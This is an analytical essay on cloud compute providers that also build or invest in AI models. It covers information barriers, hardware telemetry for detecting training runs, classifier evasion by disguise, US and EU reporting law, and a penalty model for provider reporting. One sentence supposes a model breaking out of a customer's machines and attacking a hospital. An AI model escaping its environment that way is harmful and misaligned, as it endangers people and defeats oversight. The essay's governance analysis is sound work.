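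In November 2020, the European Commission, the EU's competition authority, reached the preliminary view that Amazon's systems fed sellers' non-public data into Amazon's own retail decisions. It had examined a sample of more than 80 million transactions and about 100 million product listings. The concern was largely about automated tools, which can pass on information without any employee reading a competitor's file.

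Amazon settled the case in December 2022 without a finding that it had broken the law. It promised not to use non-public data from independent sellers for its retail business, whether through employees or automated tools. The promise covers aggregate as well as individual data, which closes the loophole the Journal had described. The promise lasts five years, and a trustee monitors compliance. If Amazon breaks it, the Commission can fine the company up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover without proving an antitrust violation.

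EU law also imposes a similar rule on some platforms. Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act bars designated "gatekeepers" from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Act. Designating those services would give labs that use them in Europe a protection that US labs lack at home.

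### Evidence from banks

Researchers can test information barriers at banks statistically because trades leave records. If information leaks from a bank's lenders to its traders, the traders should buy a borrower's shares before good news and sell before bad news more often than other traders do.

Rainer Haselmann, Christian Leuz and Sebastian Schreiber looked for this pattern in *Know Your Customer*, using German supervisors' records of individual trades and a national register of loans. They compared how a company's close lenders and other banks traded around many corporate events. The lenders built up positions in the right direction in the two weeks before the news and closed them soon afterwards. They did this even before unscheduled events, which traders could not have anticipated from a calendar.

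The researchers found that lenders' expertise in an industry or company, which could have produced the pattern without a leak, did not explain it. They could not observe the information being passed on, so the evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to reconcile with a working barrier.

In *Information flows within financial conglomerates* (2008), Massimo Massa and Zahid Rehman found that mutual funds increased their holdings in companies that had recently borrowed from a bank in the same financial group, and profited from doing so. Their evidence pointed to informal channels, such as personal acquaintance and nearby offices. If they are right, stricter controls on files would have missed much of the leakage.

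Institutions that both lend to companies and trade shares show a similar pattern. Victoria Ivashina and Zheng Sun studied institutions that received private information about a company by taking part in renegotiating its loans, then traded its shares. These trades outperformed the same managers' other trades by about 5.4 percentage points a year.

John Griffin, Tao Shu and Selim Topaloglu reached a more reassuring result in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (2012). Using records of trades made through each brokerage firm, they found little evidence that investment banks or their clients profited by trading on what the banks learned from their work on takeovers, share issues and loans. They suggested that institutions avoid using inside information in ways that investigators can trace directly to them.

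The studies cover different countries, periods and kinds of trader, so they do not directly contradict each other. Griffin and his colleagues' explanation matters for AI because it depends on trades being traceable. A suspicious share trade has a date, a price and an owner. If a DeepMind researcher heard that a method had worked at another lab and so tried it before other methods, no comparable record would exist. Barriers around AI research are therefore probably harder to enforce than those around trading, although this is an inference and nobody has measured it.

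### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

The three big cloud companies publish promises about how they use customers' data. Google Cloud states in its service terms that it will not train AI models on customer data "without Customer's prior permission or instruction". Amazon agrees in its standard cloud agreement to use a customer's content only as needed to provide its services or comply with the law. Microsoft makes similar commitments and says it does not use business customers' prompts to train its foundation models without permission.

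These promises mainly cover what a customer puts into the service. Providers need billing and usage records to run their businesses, and they generally keep more freedom to use them. Google's privacy notice treats much of this information as "service data", separate from customer data. Microsoft's standard data protection terms allow it to use certain aggregate statistics for forecasting, capacity planning and product strategy. This matters little for one customer among thousands, but a total that consists mostly of one frontier lab's usage does little to hide that usage.

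Large labs negotiate their own contracts, which may restrict the provider more than its published terms do. These contracts may also give the provider more access, as the FTC's findings on access to models and methods showed. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research are the clearest example. An information barrier cannot keep Microsoft's model developers from information that OpenAI has agreed to give them. Anthropic also rents compute from Microsoft, but has presumably not agreed to give it similar rights.

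Amazon has explained the technical limits on its access to customers' data more fully than most providers. It says that its Nitro system, the hardware and software that run its rented machines, gives its staff no way to log in and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine this claim. Amazon also says that Anthropic and the other outside developers whose models it sells through Bedrock cannot see customers' prompts, which protects those customers but does not protect Anthropic from Amazon.

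Much less is public about the separation between cloud staff and model developers inside these companies. None has publicly described a barrier for its AI partners in as much detail as the 2011 Google judgment. They may have strict internal rules, and no one has publicly shown that cloud staff at any of them passed a lab's secrets to the company's own model developers.

Chip design is a likely weak point. Google says DeepMind's researchers work directly with TPU engineers on features that Gemini models need. If those same engineers ask Anthropic or SSI what it wants from future TPUs, they learn about the plans of several competing labs. In December 2025, Amazon put the teams that build its most advanced models and its Trainium chips under one executive, Peter DeSantis. Anthropic helps design Trainium, so its requests go to an organisation that also builds competing models.

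Engineers who work inside a partner's teams pose a similar problem, because they will still remember which experiments failed after they return their badges and laptops. Broadcom's twelve-month cooling-off period would help here. AI changes quickly, so much of what an engineer remembered would be out of date after a year.

Each company also has a chief executive who answers for both the cloud business and the models. To divide scarce chips between the two, someone at that level needs to know roughly how many each will want. Northrop's order is a partial precedent. Under it, a legal officer checks what executives receive, and they may not see the most sensitive information. But Northrop's executives could supervise the supply of motors without knowing a competitor's bidding strategy, while Google's can hardly plan the supply of TPUs without knowing how many SSI wants, and they may be able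 to infer SSI's strategy from that number.

### A denial that outsiders could not check

A 2026 dispute over mathematics shows how hard it is to settle an accusation when the accused company holds both a competitor's information and the evidence of how it was used. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 of its AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science reported that month that Buckmaster said OpenAI had adopted their method after hearing about their unpublished work.

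OpenAI denied having seen the work. But Buckmaster had typed prompts into OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months. The company said these prompts could not have influenced its model.

The denial may well be true. Two groups can arrive at the same method independently, and a company with thousands of capable agents has less need to copy. To check the denial, an investigator would want to know whether Buckmaster's prompts entered any training data, which employees could read them and whether any did, and what instructions the agents received. OpenAI holds nearly all the records that would answer these questions. It could publish a selection, but outsiders would have to trust that it had left out nothing important.

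Even complete logs of access to stored prompts might not resolve the dispute. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of having heard about the work, which could happen through a rumour. A barrier around the prompts would not prevent that.

OpenAI provided Buckmaster with a software tool, whereas Google provides SSI with the machines themselves. But SSI would have the same difficulty if DeepMind published a method that resembled SSI's. An outside monitor who already had access to the logs, as in the Broadcom case, could at least say whether anyone at DeepMind had opened SSI's files. Without one, SSI could not tell from Google's denial alone whether it was true. Amazon's sellers faced this problem too. In March 2022 members of the House Judiciary Committee accused Amazon of withholding the evidence behind its internal investigation and asked the Justice Department to look into possible obstruction of Congress.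 Amazon rejected the accusation.

### Leaving a way to report

A barrier strict enough to protect SSI from DeepMind could also stop Google from telling a regulator about a danger. Broadcom was allowed to use Cisco's information only to design, make and sell chips for Cisco. If a cloud contract copied that clause word for word, an employee of the cloud provider who gave a regulator evidence of a dangerous training run might be breaching the contract.

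Contracts can let a compute provider disclose some of a customer's information to officials. Amazon's standard terms already let it use or disclose content where the law or a binding government order requires it. Voluntary reports are harder to provide for, as when an employee sees something alarming that the law doesn't require the company to disclose. A contract could name the facts that the provider may pass on, the official who may receive them and the few employees who may send them. Those employees would have to be independent of the provider's sales and research teams.

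The cloud team would also need to recognise a problem. The people at Google best able to judge whether an unusual training run is dangerous probably work at DeepMind, and a proper barrier would forbid the cloud team from asking them. Google could hire separate experts or let a government body make the judgment. Either would be harder than asking DeepMind, but asking would give DeepMind, SSI's closest competitor, the information the barrier was meant to protect.

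## What a provider can see of a training run, and what the law has it report

Google's cloud staff can detect a large training run by SSI without opening SSI's files. Their chip operating and billing records show roughly how much computing a customer has done and, with some analysis, whether it was training a model, but not what the model can do. US reporting rules for providers have mostly concerned foreign customers, and a federal privacy law may stop a provider from volunteering the same facts about an American lab.

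### Billing records and hardware readings

In March 2024, Heim and colleagues described how regulators could use such records. To find out what providers already collect, they read the privacy policies of large and small companies and interviewed six commercial providers. The table summarises their findings.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it shows | Can the customer falsify it? |
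|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, payment card and internet address | Yes | Who is renting | Much of it |
| Billing data, such as type of hardware and hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster readings, such as power use and traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the service running | Which machines are working together, and on what kind of job | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
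| Machine readings, such as how busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | The kind and size of the job, in more detail | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No | What the customer is training, and on what | Not applicable |

Billing data are hard to fake because the provider generates them. It knows which machines it assigned to a customer and for how long, sometimes to the second. A customer's identity is easier to disguise, since a shell company can rent chips for someone else. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers investigate the ultimate owners of their riskier customers, as banks do. That would be practical because very few customers can afford a frontier training run. Google already knows that SSI is its customer and has announced it.

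### Telling training from other work

A lab uses chips for small experiments, main training runs, refining trained models and serving users. In a main run, tens of thousands of chips work on one model, each handling part of the calculation and constantly exchanging results with others. From outside, the provider sees chips that are busy nearly all the time, regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic with the internet. A model that serves the public, by contrast, exchanges data with the outside world all day, and its workload rises and falls with demand.

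Training also uses different arithmetic from answering a question. To answer, a model only runs its calculation forwards. In training, the software must also work backwards through the model to find how much each of its numbers contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). The energy these extra operations use is hard to hide.

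Researchers have trained software to recognise these patterns. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that identified AI jobs with 95% accuracy, but doubted it would do as well in a commercial data centre. Researchers had mostly tested such classifiers on jobs they ran themselves, on a few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if every false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

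Newer classifiers do better. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 tests on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their software used only readings that the chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, not customers' code or data. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training jobs. A provider that checked 1,000 such jobs would raise about 30 false alarms, but it would raise far fewer if it checked only customers with enough chips for a frontier run.

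Customers may also try to disguise what they are doing. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later and found that the classifiers' accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the number format a chip is using is not a reliable way for a provider to tell training from inference. Inflection AI, a start-up, was already training large models with low-precision 8-bit numbers in 2023, although engineers often assume that training needs more precise numbers than inference does.

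An inspector who does not trust the provider's software could measure a chip's power use directly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) attached a probe to one Nvidia H200 and recorded its power draw in 930 five-second samples. The recordings were enough to separate training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was especially recognisable when the software updated the model's weights.

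A power meter for a whole building would be harder to interpret. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the meter's reading as the sum of one dominant training run, several smaller runs and a number of fine-tuning jobs, which refine existing models. It examines whether anyone could tell if the operator replaced the dominant run with inference. A cloud provider has an easier task because it can measure the power use of each customer's machines separately.

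Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time and Gargiulo used one, all made by Nvidia. Their results don't directly show how well Google could classify a job on tens of thousands of TPUs, though Google designed those chips and presumably has good tools for monitoring them.

Reinforcement learning may also make training harder to distinguish from inference. In this later stage of training, the model attempts many tasks and the software adjusts it according to the results. The attempts are inference, so for much of the time the job may look like a model serving users. This matters less with SSI, which has no users.

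### Counting the operations

Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating how much computing a customer has done. The simplest method needs only billing data and an assumption about utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that the job actually achieves:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose SSI rented 100,000 of Google's Ironwood TPUs for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The chip count is only illustrative, as SSI has not disclosed how many it uses. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* gives a peak of 4,614 trillion operations per second per chip. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume 40% utilisation.

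100,000 × 4.614 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations

Several US rules and bills have used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At this rate SSI would pass that threshold in just over six days, and the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ in about 15 hours.

The estimated number of operations depends on the number format. Ironwood reaches 4,614 trillion operations per second only with 8-bit numbers, and its peak with the more precise 16-bit format is 2,307 trillion. If SSI trained in 16 bits at the same utilisation, the total would be about 7 × 10²⁶, and the run would pass 10²⁶ after twelve and a half days. A bill for 100,000 chips does not show which format the customer used. A provider can make a more accurate estimate by reading the counters built into the chips, or by inferring operations from the flow of data through their memory.

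Even an accurate total of the computing SSI used gives only an upper limit on the size of any single training run. SSI could have used it all on one enormous run or divided it among hundreds of experiments. To tell which, Google would need network readings that show which machines were working together.

A lab could also divide a run between providers so that none of them saw a total above the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate a customer's rate of computing as well as its total, because an unusually high rate can reveal a large run before any one provider's total does. A lab may also use several suppliers for ordinary reasons. If SSI's new Nvidia machines are outside Google's data centres, Google sees only part of SSI's computing.

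The 10²⁶ threshold may also miss models that matter. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A provider told to look only for runs above the threshold would have nothing to report about most of those models. On the assumptions above, 9,216 Ironwood chips, the number Google links together in a single pod, could do 10²⁶ operations in 68 days with 8-bit numbers.

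In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models still took more than 10²⁶ operations, but that recent improvements in method have made each operation about three times as productive. If both guesses are right, a lab could now match a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations without passing the threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more companies and more harmless runs.

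Kaplan's article is about a different measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that labs set limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan sees merits and drawbacks in this. A compute provider can count chips but cannot see loss, which the lab's own software calculates, so oversight based on loss would rely more on what labs say about themselves.

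### What the readings leave out

A provider's readings don't show what data a model learned from, how it did in safety tests or what it can do. A model trained on novels and one trained on virus genomes could use the same number of chips for the same number of days. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers couldn't check such details without direct access to the customer's code and data, though confidential computing might one day let a lab prove selected facts without revealing the rest.

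Google could therefore tell a regulator little more from its readings alone than that SSI had probably done a training run of a certain size between certain dates. That would expose a lab that falsely claimed to have trained nothing large. It could also prompt the regulator to ask what precautions the lab had taken, but it could not show whether the lab's answer was true. An engineer who helps fix a failing run may happen to learn more.

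### A reporting scheme built on providers

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, check some of what those customers tell the government and, if necessary, cut off their access to computing. They compare these duties to those of airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in certain cases.

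A lab would first prove its identity and declare what it planned to do with the chips. The provider would compare this declaration with its hardware readings. If a lab had declared several small runs but its machines behaved as if they were training one large model, the provider would ask for an explanation. If the explanation was unconvincing, the provider could refer the case to the regulator.

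The scheme is meant to limit what the government learns. Providers would store detailed records but might pass them on only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, or when an investigation required it. Small customers would be exempt. An investigator could still use the stored records after an accident to find out who had trained the model and when.

One objection is that customers would not trust a provider that reports to a government, especially a foreign one. Heim and colleagues take this seriously, noting that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. They favour common international rules because some labs might move their work abroad if only American providers had to report. They suggest that countries could be required to sign up to them before receiving advanced chips, but admit that this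 might damage the American chip industry.

The providers would need supervision as well. The paper suggests spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for the providers. It also calls for extra scrutiny where a provider and a lab are closely linked, because the two might agree to hide something.

### Federal rules, mostly about foreigners

The United States adopted part of this idea in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order treated developers, data centres and foreign customers separately. Developers had to tell the government about their own training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with their security measures and safety test results. Companies that owned very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, which 100,000 Ironwood chips would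 exceed several times over.

The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. If SSI had done a training run above the threshold in Google's data centres, SSI would have had to report the run, and Google would have had to report the cluster. Google would not have had to report what SSI did there, because SSI is American.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule to carry out this part of the order. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and report any that trained a powerful enough model. Critics objected that checking every customer would do little to stop hackers, and would harm privacy and send business abroad.

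The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation did not formally end the proposal, because the identity checks were also based on a 2021 order on cyberattacks that Trump left in place. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

One reason for the focus on foreigners was that a president who declares a national emergency has broad powers over transactions with foreign persons. For domestic companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Heim and colleagues thought too narrow to support continuous reporting and checking. They concluded that a full domestic scheme would probably need new legislation.

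Export controls now come closest to a federal know-your-customer rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that the data centre receiving them will provide significant computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round limits on chip exports by renting the chips remotely.

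The rule applies above a "total processing performance" of 12 million, which is low by frontier standards. A chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and by Google's published figures, about 325 Ironwood chips would together reach the limit. To comply, a data centre operator has to know who ultimately owns its customers and how much computing they use, which is much of what Heim and colleagues wanted providers to record.

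The rule does not restrict Google's service to SSI, but it does give the government some information about American companies. It adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying US-headquartered companies if the exporter files a report. If an American lab put chips in Malaysia under this exemption, the government would learn that the chips had gone there, but not what the lab trained on them.

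The same rule formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced AI systems for government testing. The requirement would not apply to the companies that rent chips to those developers.

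### California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California's SB 1047, which passed the legislature but did not become law, would have imposed duties on compute providers that covered domestic customers. The duties would have applied whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, defined as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The provider would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to keep the records for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

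Google would probably have had to keep such a file on SSI if SSI had rented enough chips. But Google would not have had to alert anyone, so the attorney general would have needed a reason to ask for the file. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Kaplan's figures for Claude make that argument stronger than it was at the time.

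California's next attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the duties on cluster operators. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and publish certain information when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

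SSI would come under the basic duties if it began a large enough run, but not the stricter ones, because it has no revenue of its own. The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, but an affiliate must control the lab, be controlled by it or share a controlling owner with it. A minority stake like the one Alphabet reportedly holds would not normally make it an affiliate. Google has to report to California about its own Gemini models, but not about SSI's.

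SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents. A Google engineer could in principle use this channel, subject to the limits on disclosing customers' information. But the law does not oblige anyone at Google to do so, and a large training run is not in itself a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both due to take effect at the start of 2027, also regulate developers. New York will require those with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor might ask a lab for its cloud bills, but the lab's compute provider would have no separate duty to report.

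In the EU's AI Act, "provider" means the company that develops an AI model and puts it on the market, so in a case like SSI's the provider is the lab, not Google. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. But the Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a lab that has not released anything may have few obligations to the Commission.

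Heim and colleagues note that EU energy rules require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report figures such as energy consumption and the total amount of data processed. A frontier training site would be far above that threshold, but the reports cover the site as a whole, not what each tenant does there.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must report or keep records | Covers a US provider's domestic customers? |
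|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Developers, cluster owners and, for foreign customers, cloud companies | No |
| Commerce Department proposal of January 2024 | Apparently never made final | Cloud companies | No |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Developers and cluster operators | Yes, through records available on request |
| Export rule of November 2026 | In force | Exporters of advanced chips | Only some shipments abroad |
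| California SB 53 | In force | Developers | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Large developers | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Large developers | No |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Developers, for the duties described here | No |

No law now in force in the United States appears to require Google to tell a government about a training run by SSI.

### Whether a provider may report voluntarily

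Google could still voluntarily tell the government about SSI. Its contract with SSI would probably be the first obstacle, because the usual exception for disclosures required by law would not apply. Heim and colleagues also argue that providers would need to explain in their terms of service what hardware readings they collect and how they use them. Otherwise, a customer could object that Google had collected the readings for maintenance and then used them for surveillance.

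A federal law may restrict disclosure even if the contract does not. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect information that people entrust to communications and computing companies. Section 2702 of Title 18 of the US Code limits what those companies may disclose voluntarily. It applies to anyone who offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network, which seems to include Google Cloud.

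The Act protects the contents of a customer's communications more strongly than other records about the customer. Those contents might include the code and data that SSI sends to Google's machines. But the Act also bars a provider from knowingly giving a government agency a "record or other information pertaining to" a customer unless an exception applies. Such information would probably include the number of chips SSI rents and the hours it uses them. No court appears to have decided whether the Act covers the records of a training run.

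The simplest exception is the customer's consent, which SSI could give in its contract with Google. A provider may also disclose records to protect its own rights or property, for instance if a customer attacked its network.

The provider may also disclose in an emergency, if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. If Google's staff saw a model break out of a customer's machines and attack a hospital, they could call the authorities. A training run would be unlikely to qualify just because it was very large or because SSI had not mentioned it in public.

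The ban on sharing customer records applies only to disclosure to government agencies. The Act would let Google give SSI's chip counts to a private research institute, though its contract with SSI might forbid it. The Act would also do little to keep the figures from Google DeepMind. Congress was mainly worried about the government obtaining private information without proper legal process, and did not design these rules to protect a company from a supplier that competes with it.

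Even the ban on voluntary disclosure to governments has gaps. The Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local agency in the United States, so the ban doesn't cover disclosure to foreign regulators. The ban also applies only to services offered "to the public". In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company did not offer email to the public by letting a contractor use its internal system. A data centre built for a single lab might conceivably fall outside the ban for a similar reason, but a Google Cloud region open to any paying customer would not.

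A government agency can also demand records from a provider. With a suitable subpoena, it can get a customer's name, payment details, length of service and the types of service used. It usually needs a court order to get more detailed records, and must show that they are relevant to a criminal investigation. A safety regulator that only wanted to know whether a lab had begun a large run might not meet that test, since training a large model is not a crime.

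Congress could remove the obstacle by creating a reporting duty and a matching exception to the federal privacy law. It has already done this for child sexual abuse material, which online services must report to a national clearinghouse when they become aware of it. A state cannot override the federal law, so if California wanted routine reports from cloud companies, the safer course might be to require the labs to consent to them.

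## Would a provider report a lucrative customer?

Even if Congress required cloud companies to report certain training runs and removed the obstacles in privacy law, Amazon or Google would still have to decide whether to obey when the customer was worth billions of dollars to it. Banks face a similar choice under money-laundering law. They file millions of reports a year, yet one of the largest banks in the United States failed for years to report criminals using its accounts.

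### The argument for silence

The case for expecting silence has four premises:

1. The provider knows something about the lab that it ought to report.
2. Reporting it would cost the provider revenue or reduce the value of its shares in the lab.
3. The penalty for silence is smaller than that cost.
4. Nothing else gives the provider enough reason to speak.

If all four are true, a provider that cares only about money will stay silent. Each of them can be challenged.

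A provider may know very little, since it can infer the size of a training run from hardware readings but not whether the model is dangerous. This is less true of a provider that is also an investor or has engineers inside the lab. A provider can also avoid knowing by never installing software that distinguishes training from other work, and then truthfully say that it saw nothing to report.

Reporting a customer may also cost a provider less than it seems. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 "regardless of actual usage", according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If a regulator made Anthropic pause a training run, Anthropic would still owe Amazon the money. A provider without such a contract might be able to rent the machines to someone else while chips are scarce. Amazon has more to lose as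 a shareholder, but a confidential report that led to no action might not affect the share price.

Amazon could also absorb a fairly large loss. Liverance (2026), in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*, puts Anthropic's cloud contract at about $11 billion a year, or 6% of AWS's current annualized sales, and Amazon's Anthropic shares at 5.5% of Amazon's market value. On the day Anthropic set its offer price, Amazon's market value rose by about $107 billion. Most Amazon shareholders would hardly notice a loss of one or two billion dollars, but the managers responsible for Anthropic's account would notice it.

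No US law now appears to punish a provider for staying silent about a domestic customer's training run. But if a model hurt people and internal emails showed that the provider had known of the danger, victims might sue the provider as well as the lab. They would probably have to prove that the provider had a duty to act and that its silence contributed to the harm, which could be difficult. Reporting the customer also carries legal risks, because it might breach the provider's contract or the Stored Communications Act.

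If anything else would make a provider report a lucrative customer, it is probably the fear of sharing the blame for a disaster. Amazon and Google sell to hospitals, banks and governments, and some of those customers might leave a company that had hidden a warning. But AI labs want a provider that keeps their secrets, and the first one to report a lab might lose several others as customers. A reporting law that applied to every provider would reduce this risk, because labs could not avoid the law by switching providers.

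Employees may talk even if their company does not, as former Amazon employees did when they told the Wall Street Journal about its use of sellers' data. But far fewer people would know about one lab's training run, and each of them would be easier to identify. A leak may also come too late to prevent harm. The Journal's story appeared nine months after Amazon denied the practice to Congress.

Heim and colleagues worry that a provider might actively deceive as well as stay silent. In their view, a provider and a lab that are the same company or close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress in AI. Their examples of close ties are OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. They infer the danger from the companies' financial interests and give no example of such collusion.

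Collusion between a lab and its provider would do more damage than the provider's silence, because a regulator would use the provider's records to check the lab's account. If both contained the same false figure, the records would seem to confirm it. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, so any fall in the share price costs the other shareholders nearly six times as much as it costs Amazon. A lab in that position could afford to offer its provider a larger chip order in return for silence, though any record of the deal would be strong evidence against both companies.

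### How large a penalty would have to be

A simple model makes the argument more precise. Let *p* be the probability that someone discovers the provider's silence, and *F* the penalty it would then pay. Let *c* be the cost of reporting, and *g* what the provider would gain if its report delayed a rival. Silence costs the provider *pF* on average. Reporting costs it *c* but brings in *g*. A provider that cares only about money therefore reports when

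*pF* + *g* > *c*

In an April 2026 filing, Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $74.2 billion. If a report made Anthropic 1% less valuable, Amazon would lose $742 million. Suppose that the chance of discovery is one in two and that Amazon would gain nothing from a delay at Anthropic. Amazon would then expect to pay half the penalty for not reporting, so the full penalty would have to exceed about $1.48 billion for reporting to make financial sense.

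The stake has since more than doubled in value. Lichtenberg, citing Anthropic's final prospectus, puts Amazon's holding at 1.94 billion shares, worth about $161 billion at the offer price. Amazon also has notes convertible into shares worth roughly $128 billion more, but a 12% cap currently prevents it from converting them all. The table shows the smallest penalty that would make reporting worthwhile if a report reduced Anthropic's value by 1%.

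| Amazon's holding | Value | Cost of a 1% fall | Penalty needed if *p* = 0.5 | Penalty needed if *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in April 2026 filing | $74.2 billion | $742 million | $1.48 billion | $7.42 billion |
| Shares at the offer price | $161 billion | $1.61 billion | $3.22 billion | $16.1 billion |
| Shares plus all notes, converted | $289 billion | $2.89 billion | $5.78 billion | $28.9 billion |

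The assumed 1% fall may be too small for bad news about safety. Anthropic's value rose by about a sixth on its first day of trading.

New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. The fine applies only to developers, so Amazon would pay nothing for staying silent about Anthropic. If providers faced the same fine, with a 50% chance of paying it, reporting would be worthwhile only if it cost Amazon less than $500,000, or about a fortieth of a cent for each Anthropic share it holds.

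### What the model leaves out

Someone who discovers that Amazon stayed silent will usually also discover what it hid, and Anthropic's shares will fall then. Silence would therefore cost Amazon *p*(*F* + *c*) on average, and it would report when *pF* + *g* > (1 − *p*)*c*. At the offer price and with even odds of discovery, counting this later loss halves the penalty needed to make Amazon report, to $1.61 billion. If discovery is almost certain, even a small penalty is enough, because silence only postpones the loss.

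The model also omits the damage that silence might do to the provider's own investment. Suppose Amazon's silence made an accident that wiped out Anthropic's value one percentage point more likely. Amazon's expected loss would be about $1.61 billion, as much as the assumed cost of reporting. A shareholder that took such an accident seriously might report even without the threat of a fine.

However, that shareholder could warn only the lab. This may often be the most attractive choice for a company with consultation rights, such as Amazon or Google at Anthropic. A private warning protects the public if the lab fixes the problem. But if the lab thinks the warning is mistaken, or that a fix would take too long, nobody outside the two companies will know that they disagreed.

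Employees decide whether to report a customer, and their interests differ from their employer's. A sales manager whose bonus depends on one account may lose a large part of a year's income by reporting it, whereas Amazon would lose a tiny part of its value. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, found that reporting also depends on who pays the person making the report. Some employees will obey a reporting law without weighing their own interests, and others may be too busy to notice a problem.

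The provider also has some control over the chance of discovery, because it decides which records to keep and who may see them. A larger fine might encourage it to keep fewer records.

### Rivals that report too readily

If there is no penalty for silence, *F* is zero and the condition for reporting becomes *g* > *c*. Under current US law, the providers with a financial reason to report an American customer are therefore mainly competitors that would gain more from the customer's delay than they would lose in business.

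A rival has the same incentive to report when nothing is wrong, because it still gains *g* if it invents or exaggerates a danger. It incurs *c* and risks a penalty for the false report, but the penalty may be small if the report is vague enough to pass for an honest mistake. If a regulator paused the lab's training for a month to investigate, the rival would gain a month even if the investigation found no problem.

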